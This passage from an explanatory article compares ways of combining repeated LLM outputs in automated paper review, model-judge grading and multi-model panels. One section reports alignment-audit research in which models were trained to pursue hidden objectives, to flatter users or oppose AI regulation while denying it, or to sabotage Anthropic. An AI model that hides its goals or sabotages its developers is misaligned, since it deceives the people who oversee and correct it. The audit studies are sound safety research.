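| Rejected papers wrongly accepted | 0.45 ± 0.11 | 0.43 ± 0.10 | 0.42 ± 0.10 |
| Accepted papers wrongly rejected | 0.15 ± 0.07 | 0.15 ± 0.07 | 0.09 ± 0.06 |

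Five reviews score better than one on every row, but these figures don't establish a real difference. The intervals overlap almost entirely, and they are about as wide as you would expect from a sample of 100 papers, with about 35 accepted by ICLR. On a sample of that size, five reviews decided roughly two more accepted papers and two more rejected papers correctly. Even if no other decisions changed, chance alone would move all four in the same direction one time in eight. The agreement between the rows adds little evidence, because every row comes from the same accept and reject decisions.

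The apparent drop with three reviews is probably noise too. The researchers computed balanced accuracy after randomly discarding papers from the larger group until both groups were the same size. Calculating it directly from the two error rates instead gives 0.70 for one review, 0.71 for three and 0.745 for five.

A larger test, on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, gives another reason for doubt. The five-review version had a balanced accuracy of 0.69, wrongly accepting 45% of the rejected papers and rejecting 17% of the accepted ones. These results are about what a single review achieved in the smaller test. The five-review version was the best of 13 configurations in that test, so the winner's curse would explain why its score fell. One review of each of the same 1,000 papers would settle the question, but the published comparison doesn't include this.

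The two accounts also concern different models, so both could be right. Together they are consistent with any gain from zero to a few percentage points.

A large gain would require errors that vary from run to run. If every accepted paper had a 15% chance of a wrong rejection in each review, a majority vote of five reviews would wrongly reject fewer than 3% of them. The observed rates were 9% in the small test and 17% in the large one. The comparison is rough because the area chair doesn't simply count votes, but it suggests that the five reviews tend to misjudge the same papers.

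### A lenient bias that repetition did not remove

Yamada and colleagues also tested the reviewer on papers from 2025, after o4-mini's training cutoff, because the model might have seen earlier decisions during training. For a human comparison, they used a NeurIPS 2021 experiment in which about 10% of submissions went to two separate committees. The scores in the human column come from taking one committee's decisions as correct and grading the other's against them.

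| Measure | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 | Human committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Rejected papers wrongly accepted | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Accepted papers wrongly rejected | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

The fall from 0.69 to 0.66 could reflect some memory of the older decisions, but it is small enough to be chance. The reviewer's balanced accuracy is close to the human figure in both periods, but it makes different errors. The Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected, whereas the human committee rejected half of the papers that the other committee had accepted. The reviewer's error rates imply that it accepted about 58% of the older papers and 66% of those from 2025, compared with ICLR's 35% and 44%.

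The higher F1 is not evidence of better judgement. F1 does not count correct rejections, so lenient reviewers tend to score higher. Scores also rise when more of the papers deserve acceptance. A program that accepted every paper would score 0.52 on the older set and 0.61 on the newer one, both above the human committee's 0.49.

Combining five reviews can't correct a tendency that all five share. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. When the researchers told o4-mini to reject papers if it was uncertain, it became stricter but hardly better at telling good papers from bad ones. A single review wrongly accepted 18% of the rejected papers instead of 45%, but it also wrongly rejected 41% of the accepted papers instead of 15%. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.72 to 0.73.

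How strict a reviewer is depends heavily on the model. In the 2024 tests by Lu, Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o wrongly accepted only 4% of the rejected papers when it made its own decisions, and rejected 76% of the accepted ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 95% of the papers that the conference had rejected. The researchers got more balanced results by ignoring the models' decisions and accepting every paper above a fixed score, which was 6 for GPT-4o and 8 for Claude. A conference that uses such a reviewer would need to set this cut-off on papers with known decisions, however many reviews it collects. (The next section covers averaging the scores themselves.)

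Other evidence also suggests that model reviewers are lenient. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), they missed known errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had never received. Supplying the figures raised the scores slightly and made the models even worse at finding errors.

Such a reviewer can still be very consistent. *APRES* (2026) reran the same model reviewer on the same papers and found that decisions differed less often between runs than between two human committees. The paper presents this consistency as a more reliable signal of quality. But a reviewer that accepted every paper would also be perfectly consistent, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that the decisions are right.

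### When the meta-review departs from the reviews

A meta-review can also make the decision worse. *AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for reviewing proposals for telescope time, which was tested on abstracts of proposals that had won time on the Hubble Space Telescope. Rejected proposals are confidential, so the researchers made substitutes by deleting about a third of the sentences in the successful abstracts, shuffling the rest, and replacing exact numbers and instrument names with vague terms. They then tested whether the open model Qwen-2.5-72B would accept the originals and reject the damaged versions.

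| Procedure | Originals accepted (%) | Damaged versions rejected (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 79.8 | 58.5 | 69.1 |
| Two reviewers and a meta-review | 80.5 | 48.2 | 64.3 |
| Two reviewers, a meta-review and a final audit | 87.1 | 46.7 | 66.9 |

Wang, Xiao and colleagues emphasise the 87% in the last row, but the single reviewer did best on average. Adding the second reviewer and the meta-review barely changed the result on the originals and lowered it by ten percentage points on the damaged versions. The final audit, which checks the output for invented claims and contradictions, made the system accept more originals and more damaged versions.

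The researchers point out that a damaged abstract still describes attractive science, which makes it hard to reject. That is a fair criticism of the test, and real rejected proposals might give different results. But the single reviewer rejected more abstracts of the same kind, so this difficulty can't explain the drop.

The researchers' observations suggest a better explanation. The meta-review often differed from the individual assessments. With only two reviewers, there is no majority when they disagree, so the decision depends entirely on the model that writes the synthesis. The researchers had tried using more reviewers, but the extra reports mostly repeated the same criticisms. The reviews may not have been fully independent, since the model is told in its system prompt to play several reviewers, perhaps within a single output.

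A simple program can detect one form of this problem by comparing the final decision with those in the individual reviews. It can send the case to a person if the meta-review rejects a paper that most reviewers accepted, or accepts one that most rejected.

### Finding an error and keeping it in the report

A reviewer can agree with a conference's decisions without noticing what is wrong with a paper. The AI Scientist proposed a network with a layer that was supposed to expand its input, but the code used only two of the layer's outputs, which defeated the purpose. The automated review recommended rejection and included a request for more detail about that layer, but it didn't identify the error.

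*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from papers with errors inserted in known places. For each of 257 published papers, a model mapped the claims and the evidence for them. The researchers then had passages rewritten to contradict the paper, some in its main claims and others in minor details. This produced 1,164 altered papers with one contradiction each.

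Their own reviewer, based on Claude Sonnet 4, reads a paper three times, first to write an outline, then to take detailed critical notes, and finally to write the review. With four reviews per paper, at least one reported the contradiction in more than 70% of the cases where it affected a main claim. This figure measures coverage, since the test gives full credit for an error if even one review finds it.

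Teo and colleagues also varied the number of reviews from one to six. The second review brought the largest gain, and detection was still rising at six. Independent reviews always give this pattern. If each review has a 30% chance of catching an error, the second review adds 21 percentage points to the chance that at least one catches it, the third adds 15 and the sixth adds 5.

These gains may not carry over to a merged report, because an area chair that looks for consensus may drop an error that only one of six reviews mentions. The test also doesn't count unfounded criticisms, which accumulate with every extra review, as false alarms do in code review.

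One careful review can catch more contradictions than several ordinary ones. A single review from the three-pass system caught substantially more than competing systems, including The AI Scientist's reviewer, even though some of those used three or four reviews. The choice of model explains part of the difference, because the competitors used GPT models and one improved considerably when the researchers switched it to Claude.

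All the systems did worse on real mistakes. Teo and colleagues tested them on papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error. The three-pass system raised a concern similar to the stated reason for withdrawal for 26% of these papers, and The AI Scientist's reviewer did so for 14%.

Even hundreds of samples can miss much of what human reviewers notice. In *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, Parsa and Rezaei (2026) had DeepSeek V4 Flash write 512 concerns, in independent calls, about each of ten ICLR 2026 submissions. Only 656 of the 5,120 concerns were distinct, and they covered 80 of the 178 issues that human reviewers had raised. In a second version, the software rejected repeats and gave the model a list of concerns to avoid, so the calls were no longer independent. This version covered 140 issues but used about five times as many tokens.

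An author can't use 512 concerns, so Parsa and Rezaei also tried to reduce a pool of 256 per paper to the best 32. An ideal selection, made with knowledge of the human reviews, covered 79% of the issues they raised, weighted by seriousness, which was as much as the full pool covered. Models that selected without seeing the human reviews covered only 40% to 44%.

Most of the loss came from picking one concern to represent each group of similar ones. In about half of the groups that matched a human issue, only one member stated the issue precisely enough to count. Merging five comments about an experiment into one sentence can lose detail in the same way, because a general complaint about weak baselines can replace the one comment that names the missing comparison.

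The exact percentages depend on which model judges whether two concerns match. GPT-5.6 Sol, used for the main figures, found 660 matches among 45,568 pairs, while DeepSeek V4 Flash found eight at the same threshold. A concern that matches no human issue can still be valid, so the figures measure agreement with reviewers, not the full value of the feedback.

### Combining investigations of a model

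Merging has produced a much larger gain in *alignment audits*, which look for hidden or harmful tendencies in a language model. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams who didn't know the objective to find it. In the later *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic gave the same task to an agent that could question the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. Anthropic reports that a single investigation found the objective 13% of the time. When the researchers ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine the findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

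Anthropic attributes the low success rate of single investigations to agents fixating on early hypotheses. An agent that notices a strange behavior in the target may spend the rest of its time on it, even if the behavior is only a symptom of the target's objective. Parallel investigations each start from scratch and can follow different leads, and the agent that combines them can see which leads produced evidence.

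Parallel audits also collect new information, whereas five reviews of one paper all draw on the same text. Each investigator asks the target its own questions and gets its own answers. One may find a suspicious document in the training data while another finds the matching behaviour in conversation. Merging their reports can then support a conclusion that neither investigator reached alone. A plurality vote would be a poor substitute for merging, because investigators find the objective in only 13% of runs.

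The combined result could still be much better. If each investigation had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time. Combining many investigations therefore probably succeeded much less often than at least one of them did, which would mean that the final agent sometimes failed to recognise a correct finding.

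Anthropic also cautions that the researchers developed and tested the agent on the same hidden-objective task, so its success rates could be lower on other models. Objectives that researchers plant may also differ from those that arise by accident.

Later work has tested single investigations on many more models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly opposing AI regulation, and not to admit to them. A new agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded in about 37% of runs with ordinary conversation and in more than half with the best tools. These figures are averages over separate runs, so they don't show how much pooling the runs would help.

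They do show where pooling is likely to help. If every investigation had a 37% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 90% of the time. But the agent found flattery in nearly every run, so more runs would add little there. With one of the models that opposed AI regulation, it never succeeded using conversation alone, but it succeeded in 88% of runs when it could also use a tool that answers questions about the target's internal activity. If an investigator never triggers the behaviour, a second one with the same methods probably won't either, so a different tool helps more than another run.

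Pooling would also make the final choice harder. Each investigation in *AuditBench* could name up to ten behaviours and counted as a success if any was right, so five investigations could leave an auditor with up to 50 candidates. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often failed to recognise the hidden behaviour even after observing it, and that some pursued false leads because of misleading evidence.

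*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial closer to practice, in which a human auditor worked with an automated agent on five models and made the final judgement. The auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their aims, so they were easier to detect than the models in *AuditBench*.

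## Grading the same answer several times

A model judge can score an answer on a scale, choose the better of two answers, or decide whether an answer meets each criterion on a list. Grades are easier to combine than reports because software can average numbers and count verdicts without calling a model again.

The benefit of repeated grading depends heavily on the form of the grade. In two experiments from 2026, averaging eight scores from 1 to 10 raised accuracy by almost ten percentage points, while a vote among three yes-or-no verdicts raised it by less than half a percentage point.

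### What one score measures

A judge that scores an answer from 1 to 10 has some probability of giving each number, so a single score is one draw from a distribution. The same is true of a choice between answers. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, asked three small open models to pick the best of five answers, and repeated each request 100 times. The rate of agreement between the three models ranged from 17% to 100% across repetitions.

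If the judge gives score $s$ with probability $p(s)$, its expected score is

$$\mu = \sum_s s\,p(s)$$

The mean of $k$ independent scores estimates $\mu$ with a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single score. Averaging four scores therefore gives half the standard error of a single score.

Suppose a model grades two reviews of the same code change, with these probabilities:

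| Score | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 40% |
| 7 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 40% | 10% |

Review A's expected score is 7.3 and review B's is 6.7, so this judge rates A higher on average. But if it scores each review only once, they tie 33% of the time and B wins 11% of the time. If we compare the means of eight scores per review, A wins 95% of the time, B wins 2%, and the rest are ties.

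The most likely score is 7 for both reviews, so software that kept only that score would rate them equally. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that two answers can have the same most likely score but different expected scores.

### Eight scores instead of one

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested averaging on 1,753 requests from RewardBench 2, each with four candidate answers, one of which is the right choice. The judge reads one answer at a time, writes a short explanation and gives a whole number from 1 to 10. The judge succeeds if the right answer has the highest average score, and a tie counts as a failure.

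Scoring each answer eight times at temperature 1 raised GPT-5.4's accuracy as a judge from 71.7% to 81.5%. Two smaller models from the same family gained more.

| Judge | One score (%) | Two scores (%) | Three scores (%) | Five scores (%) | Eight scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7 | 77.3 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8 | 73.0 | 74.8 | 77.1 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3 | 60.8 | 65.4 | 69.6 | 71.4 |

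Eight scores from the mini model beat one score from the full model by 7.5 points and cost 1.2 times as much. Eight scores from the nano model nearly matched one from the full model at 0.4 times the cost. The best result in the study, 85.8%, also came from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It used eight scores and one extra sentence in the prompt that told the judge what to look for in that type of request. For GPT-5.4, that sentence added 3.0 points with one score per answer and 2.1 points with eight.

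Much of the gain comes from breaking ties. The scores for a single answer varied little, with an average standard deviation of about 0.3 points, but the four answers often had the same whole-number score. Averaging eight scores instead of using one reduced the tie rate from 20.4% to 4.5%. Even a second score helps a lot, because the average can then fall halfway between two whole numbers.

The scoring rule makes this gain look larger than it would be for software that has to return one answer, because such software can break ties at random and will sometimes be right. If every tie were between the right answer and one wrong answer, random choice would raise the two results to 81.9% and 83.8%, and eight scores would add only about two points. The gain would be larger if ties included more wrong answers or left out the right one. The figures also imply that a wrong answer won outright more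 often with eight scores (14% of requests) than with one (8%), because the extra scores broke some ties in favor of a wrong answer.

With one score per answer, temperature hardly affected accuracy, which was 71% to 73% at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Averaging helped more as temperature rose, adding 4.6 points at temperature 0 (from 72.5% to 77.1%) and 9.8 points at temperature 1. It can help at temperature 0 only because the outputs still vary slightly there, as described earlier.

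Lail and Markham turned off the models' reasoning mode in all these tests. They point out that longer reasoning might reduce the noise by itself, leaving less for averaging to remove. The test items averaged only about 576 tokens, so the results may not carry over to reviews of long documents.

### Summing scores from several critiques

Some judges are trained to write a critique before scoring. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its own grading principles for the question, criticises all the candidate answers, and scores each from 1 to 10. The software samples several such critiques, shuffling the answers before each one, and adds up each answer's scores. The paper calls this voting, but it ranks the answers the same way as the mean. Eight scores from 1 to 10 can have 73 different sums, so ties become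 rare.

Across several benchmarks, the model chose the best answer 67.9% of the time with one sampled critique, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. With a single critique from greedy decoding, it scored 69.9%, only about one point below the result with 32 samples. An ordinary judge built on the same base model gained just 0.6 points from eight samples. The gain was much smaller than on RewardBench 2, which may be because this test broke ties at random, although the models and temperatures also differed.

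Filtering the critiques helped more than adding extra samples. The researchers trained a second model to predict whether a critique was correct and summed only the scores from the better half. This raised accuracy to 72.0% with eight critiques and 72.8% with 32.

### Voting on yes-or-no criteria

Long reports are often graded against a checklist. *LifeSearch*, a test of AI agents that search the web and write reports, has 4,014 criteria for 203 tasks, about 20 per task. One criterion is whether a report states the correct monthly price of a subscription. To choose a judge, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) had experts label 20 reports on a total of 402 criteria, then ran 11 judge configurations three times each on the same reports. The table shows five of the configurations.

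| Judge | Reasoning | One pass (%) | Majority of three (%) | Same verdict in all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 84.25 | 84.33 | 98.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | high | 81.43 | 81.84 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | high | 79.35 | 79.10 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | off | 75.95 | 76.37 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | off | 75.62 | 75.62 | 99.0 |

The majority verdict was at most 0.42 percentage points more accurate than the average single pass. Majority voting raised accuracy in four of the 11 configurations, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in three. Wang, Jin and colleagues therefore use a single pass.

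The agreement rates limit how much voting could have raised accuracy. When three yes-or-no verdicts are not unanimous, exactly one differs from the majority, so the vote changes a third of the verdicts on that criterion. If the passes disagree on a share $d$ of the criteria, voting can therefore raise average accuracy by at most $d/3$. For GPT-5.5 without reasoning, the passes disagreed on five of the 402 criteria. The majority was right on all five, so voting achieved the maximum possible gain, which was only 0.4 percentage points.

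The DeepSeek judge had more room to improve. Its passes disagreed on 35 criteria, so voting could have added as much as 2.9 points. It added only 0.4 because, as the published figures imply, the majority was right on 20 of the 35, little better than chance.

Yes-or-no verdicts also don't allow the tie-breaking that helped on RewardBench 2, because the software turns the average of three passes back into a yes or a no. If it kept the average instead, it could give two thirds of a point for a criterion that passed twice. That might help to rank reports, but *LifeSearch* measured only the accuracy of the verdicts. A report's total score is already an average over about 20 criteria, so two reports are less likely to tie than if each got a single score from 1 to 10.

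*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), however, reports that a majority vote improved verdicts on criteria, with diminishing returns, and suggests starting with three to five votes. Its results could differ from those in *LifeSearch* because some judges give less consistent verdicts across repeated runs than the judges used there.

### When a judge disagrees with itself

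In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found much less consistent judges. They ran three open models three times on the same inputs and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. One task, also a yes-or-no question, was to decide whether a summary was factually consistent with its source.

| Judge | Agreement between runs (alpha) | One run (%) | Majority of three (%) | No sampling (%) |
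|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

The percentages are balanced accuracies against human labels. Voting added 2.3 and 2.5 points for the two less consistent judges and 1.2 points for the most consistent one. Voting can therefore help with yes-or-no verdicts when a judge often gives different verdicts on the same answer. This suggests that the gain in *LifeSearch* was small largely because its judges were highly consistent.

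The consistency figures from these two experiments use different scales. *LifeSearch* counts how often all three verdicts match, which can be high by chance if one verdict is very common. If 95% of verdicts are "yes", two judges that guess at that rate will agree 90.5% of the time. But chance can't explain the *LifeSearch* figures if the labelled reports resemble those in the main test, where agents met between 35% and 63% of the weighted criteria, so neither verdict was rare.

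Agreement in *Rating Roulette* was lower still when the judges compared two conversations and could answer "first", "second" or "tie". Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of these comparisons.

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching sampling off, so that the judge always gives the same output, makes it less accurate. The loss was only 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with one sampled run, no larger than the standard deviation between runs, but 1.4 to 3.0 points compared with the vote. Switching sampling off therefore reduces accuracy mainly because it leaves no differing outputs to vote on.

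### Mean, median or mode

The choice of rule matters most when scores are coarse. Reviews A and B in the earlier example both have a median and a mode of 7. With enough scores, comparing medians or modes would almost always give a tie, while the means would settle at 7.3 and 6.7.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared these rules without repeated sampling. They read the probability of each score directly from the model and calculated the distribution's mean, median and mode. This takes one call per answer but requires access to token probabilities. In the test below, the judge scored two answers separately from 1 to 9, without written reasoning, and a tie earned half a point.

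| Rule | GPT-4o (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0 | 72.2 |
| Median | 84.6 | 73.6 |
| Mean, rounded to a whole number | 85.2 | 75.0 |
| Mean | 88.0 | 79.3 |

The mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons across four models and several ways of asking. Ties explain nearly all of the difference in the table. For GPT-4o, the mode tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the mean picked the better answer 72% of the time. A tie counts as 0.5, so replacing it with 0.72 on 17% of pairs adds 3.7 of the observed 4.0 percentage points. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *JudgeMoE* that scores computed from the whole distribution usually beat a single decoded score.

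A finer scale helps the median but not the mode. When Wang, Zhang and Choi asked Llama for scores from 1 to 99, the median's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 76.5%, while the mode's stayed at about 72%.

The median can discard useful information because it resists extreme grades. If a judge scores a review 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2, the mean is 6.8 and the median is 8. The 2 could be a slip, or it could come from the only run that noticed a false claim. Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried a cautious rule that gives an answer a low score if the judge assigns that score even a 1% chance. This rule beat the median in three of the four comparisons on the 9-point scale, which suggests that the low end of the distribution often contained information about quality.

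Having the judge write a short explanation before the score narrowed the distributions. GPT-4o's average standard deviation on one benchmark fell from 10% of the scale to 4%, and Llama's accuracy using the mean score fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. But each of these distributions came from a single explanation, chosen by greedy decoding. When a judge samples a new explanation each time, as in Lail and Markham's experiment, the explanations also vary in which features of the answer they address. Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test whether averaging over many explanations would restore the lost accuracy.

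### Changing the wording of the prompt

Any quirk in a prompt's wording can affect every run of that prompt. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models a grading prompt and four paraphrases of it, at near-zero temperature. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, another scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Five runs of an unchanged prompt had a kappa of 0.89, but the five wordings averaged 0.40 in the paper's breakdown by task and model. Human graders who received the same wordings reached about 0.80. The model's agreement was about as low under ordinary sampling, where five runs of an unchanged prompt at temperature 0.7 had a kappa of 0.39.

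The researchers then used three sets with human ratings to compare several rules for combining the five grades. The table shows each rule's correlation with the human ratings.

| Rule | UPHELD | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt alone | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Mode of five | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Mean of five | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Grade given by more than half | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
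| Grade given by more than half, otherwise the mean | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The mean beat the mode on all three sets. Subasic and colleagues recommend the rule in the fourth row, which they call plurality, although it requires more than half of the grades to match. Part of its lead seems to come from leaving out the answers on which no grade reached a majority. Across the study's tasks with more than two possible grades, a majority formed in only 59% of cases. When the mean is used for the answers without a majority, the rule does better than the plain mean on one set and worse on two.

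Someone who has to grade every answer therefore has little reason to prefer the required majority, though it could still help decide which answers to send to a person. The experiment can't show that different wordings are better than repeated runs of one prompt, because the researchers did not test repeated runs with the same number of calls. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come just from judging more than once.

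### Consistent judges can still be wrong

In *LifeSearch*, Gemini 3.5 Flash without reasoning gave the same verdict in all three passes on 99.0% of the criteria, the highest rate of the 11 configurations. Its accuracy was the lowest, at 75.62%. The majority verdict was wrong on 98 criteria, and the figures imply that all three passes agreed on 96 of those. With high reasoning effort and its default temperature, the same model gave three matching verdicts less often (94.8%) but was more accurate (82.42%).

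Some of those errors may not be the judge's fault. The experts initially disagreed on 65 of the 402 criteria and settled the labels by discussion, so some criteria were open to interpretation. But the other judges were scored against the same labels, and the best was nearly nine points more accurate.

Setting the temperature to 0 can give the same false reassurance. In earlier work summarised by *Reliability without Validity* (2026), judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty measured perfect consistency at temperature 0 for all three of their judges, but warn that a judge that always makes the same mistake would be just as consistent.

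As with numerical estimates, averaging grades reduces random error but not bias. If a judge tends to pick whichever of two answers comes first, repeating the comparison in the same order doesn't remove that bias. Running it once in each order helps, especially if the software averages the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts. Suppose a judge picks answer A with probability 0.9 when A comes first, and picks B with probability 0.6 when B comes first. Its two most likely verdicts cancel out, but its average probability for A is 0.65. In one of Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, with Llama-3.1-8B and ties allowed, averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.

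A modest number of grades is often enough to remove the noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated each judgement 50 times and found that the gains flattened after about 20. Averaging scores over the many answers in a test set already helps to cancel random errors. *MÖVE* (2026) graded 200 items per task ten times with GPT-4o mini, and the 95% confidence intervals for average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide. That is narrow enough to tell a good model from a poor one, but about as wide as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

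Neither more items nor more runs remove the difference between judges. *CyclicJudge* (2026) splits the variance of an average grade into random noise, which shrinks as data accumulate, and judge bias, which depends on how many different judges took part. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for the size of a test set, because disagreement between judges stays in the error however many items the test contains. (The next section covers panels of different models.)

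*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) shows how large this bias can be in recent models. It took 23 pairs of AI systems for which human votes had established a preference, and counted how many verdicts a judge needed to reproduce it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so with 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, while eight pairs required 50 or more human votes. The more capable Claude Opus 5.5 did not reproduce the human preference on eight pairs at any sample size tested, and GPT-6 Luna failed on 16. On those pairs, the judge either preferred the other system or was too evenly split for the available verdicts to establish a preference.

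Repeated grading can show how noisy a judge is, but detecting its bias requires labels from another source. *LifeSearch* used 402 expert labels to choose a judge that was 8.6 points more accurate than the worst configuration. That difference was about 20 times the largest gain from voting.

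## One model sampled repeatedly compared with several models

Comparing several models can show which mistakes are peculiar to one of them, which repeated runs of a single model can't do. Suppose all five runs of one model make the same false claim about a loop. If four other models don't make it, the error is probably specific to the first model. If they also make it, the cause is probably something all the models share, such as a missing file, a misleading question or similar training data.

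### A fair comparison

A panel of five models makes five calls, so it should be compared with five runs of one model on the same questions rather than one. The panel's members should also be about equally accurate. Suppose one model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and two weaker models join it in a vote. They change the result only when both disagree with the first model. If all three err independently, the vote is right 92.8% of the time when the weaker models are each 80% accurate, but only 86.8% when they are each 70% accurate. The vote is more accurate than the first model alone only if the two equally accurate weaker models are each right more than 75% of the time.

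Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared a panel of three different models of similar accuracy with three runs of the best one. The panel scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average. It led by one to five points in all 60 ways of dividing up the samples, although these divisions reuse the same answers. Errors correlated at 0.80 between runs of one model and 0.42 between different models. On MATH-500, where the correlation between models was 0.59, the panel led by 2.0 points, which could have been due to chance.

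Panels of unequal models do worse. Chen also formed every trio from 15 models of mixed strength. On the hard multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, the vote scored ten points below the trio's best member on average. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested all 4,060 trios of 30 models on the same benchmark, and the vote beat the best member in only 10% of them. The figure rose to 19% when Kim picked the best member on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half. These trios were compared with a single answer from the best member, and several runs of it might have been harder to beat.

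Picking the models that disagree most doesn't solve this, because weak models disagree more. One of Kim's diversity measures, the share of questions that two models don't both get right, ranked the trios almost exactly by their average error rate (correlation 0.991). After adjusting for accuracy, the most reliable sign of a smaller gain was a larger share of questions that two members both got wrong, but even this measure was only slightly better than chance at predicting which trios would beat their best member.

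The evidence on merging is also mixed. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that merging several outputs from one strong model beat merging outputs from different models on many benchmarks, particularly when the models differed in quality. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested its procedure with only the best model in its mix and reports that its gains came from mixing models, not from extra sampling.

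### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice would give 13% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no published link between them.

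Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond that level:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same probability for two independent models that match them in accuracy and spread their wrong answers evenly over the options. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent ones would. The trend could partly reflect the questions, since the few that strong models still miss may have a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key.

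This similarity also affects judges. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose answers to multiple-choice questions resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. A judge from a different company may therefore not be independent.

### Separating common error from random error

Numerical estimates allow a more exact division of the error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small open models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate that is 100 times too high has an error of 2. For run $k$ on question $j$, they split the error into three parts:

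$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

The model's overall bias is $\mu$, its additional error on that question in every run is $c_j$, and $u_{jk}$ is what varies from run to run. If $A$ is the variance of $c_j$ over the questions and $B$ is the average variance of $u_{jk}$, the mean of $N$ runs has an expected squared error of

$$\mu^2 + A + \frac{B}{N}$$

For the median model, $A$ made up 90.6% of $A + B$, so averaging thirty runs reduced the error of a single run by just 1.7%. If the runs had been centred on the right answer to each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

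Errors had a correlation of 0.906 between two runs of the same model and 0.591 between runs of two different models. If the models' errors vary by similar amounts, about 59% of the error variance is shared across models, 32% is specific to each model and 9% varies between runs. Combining several models can reduce both the model-specific and run-to-run parts, while repeated runs of one model reduce only the run-to-run part.

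Some of the common error follows a pattern in which all 15 models tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. This pattern explained only about a sixth of $A$, and wrong answer keys explained little of the rest.

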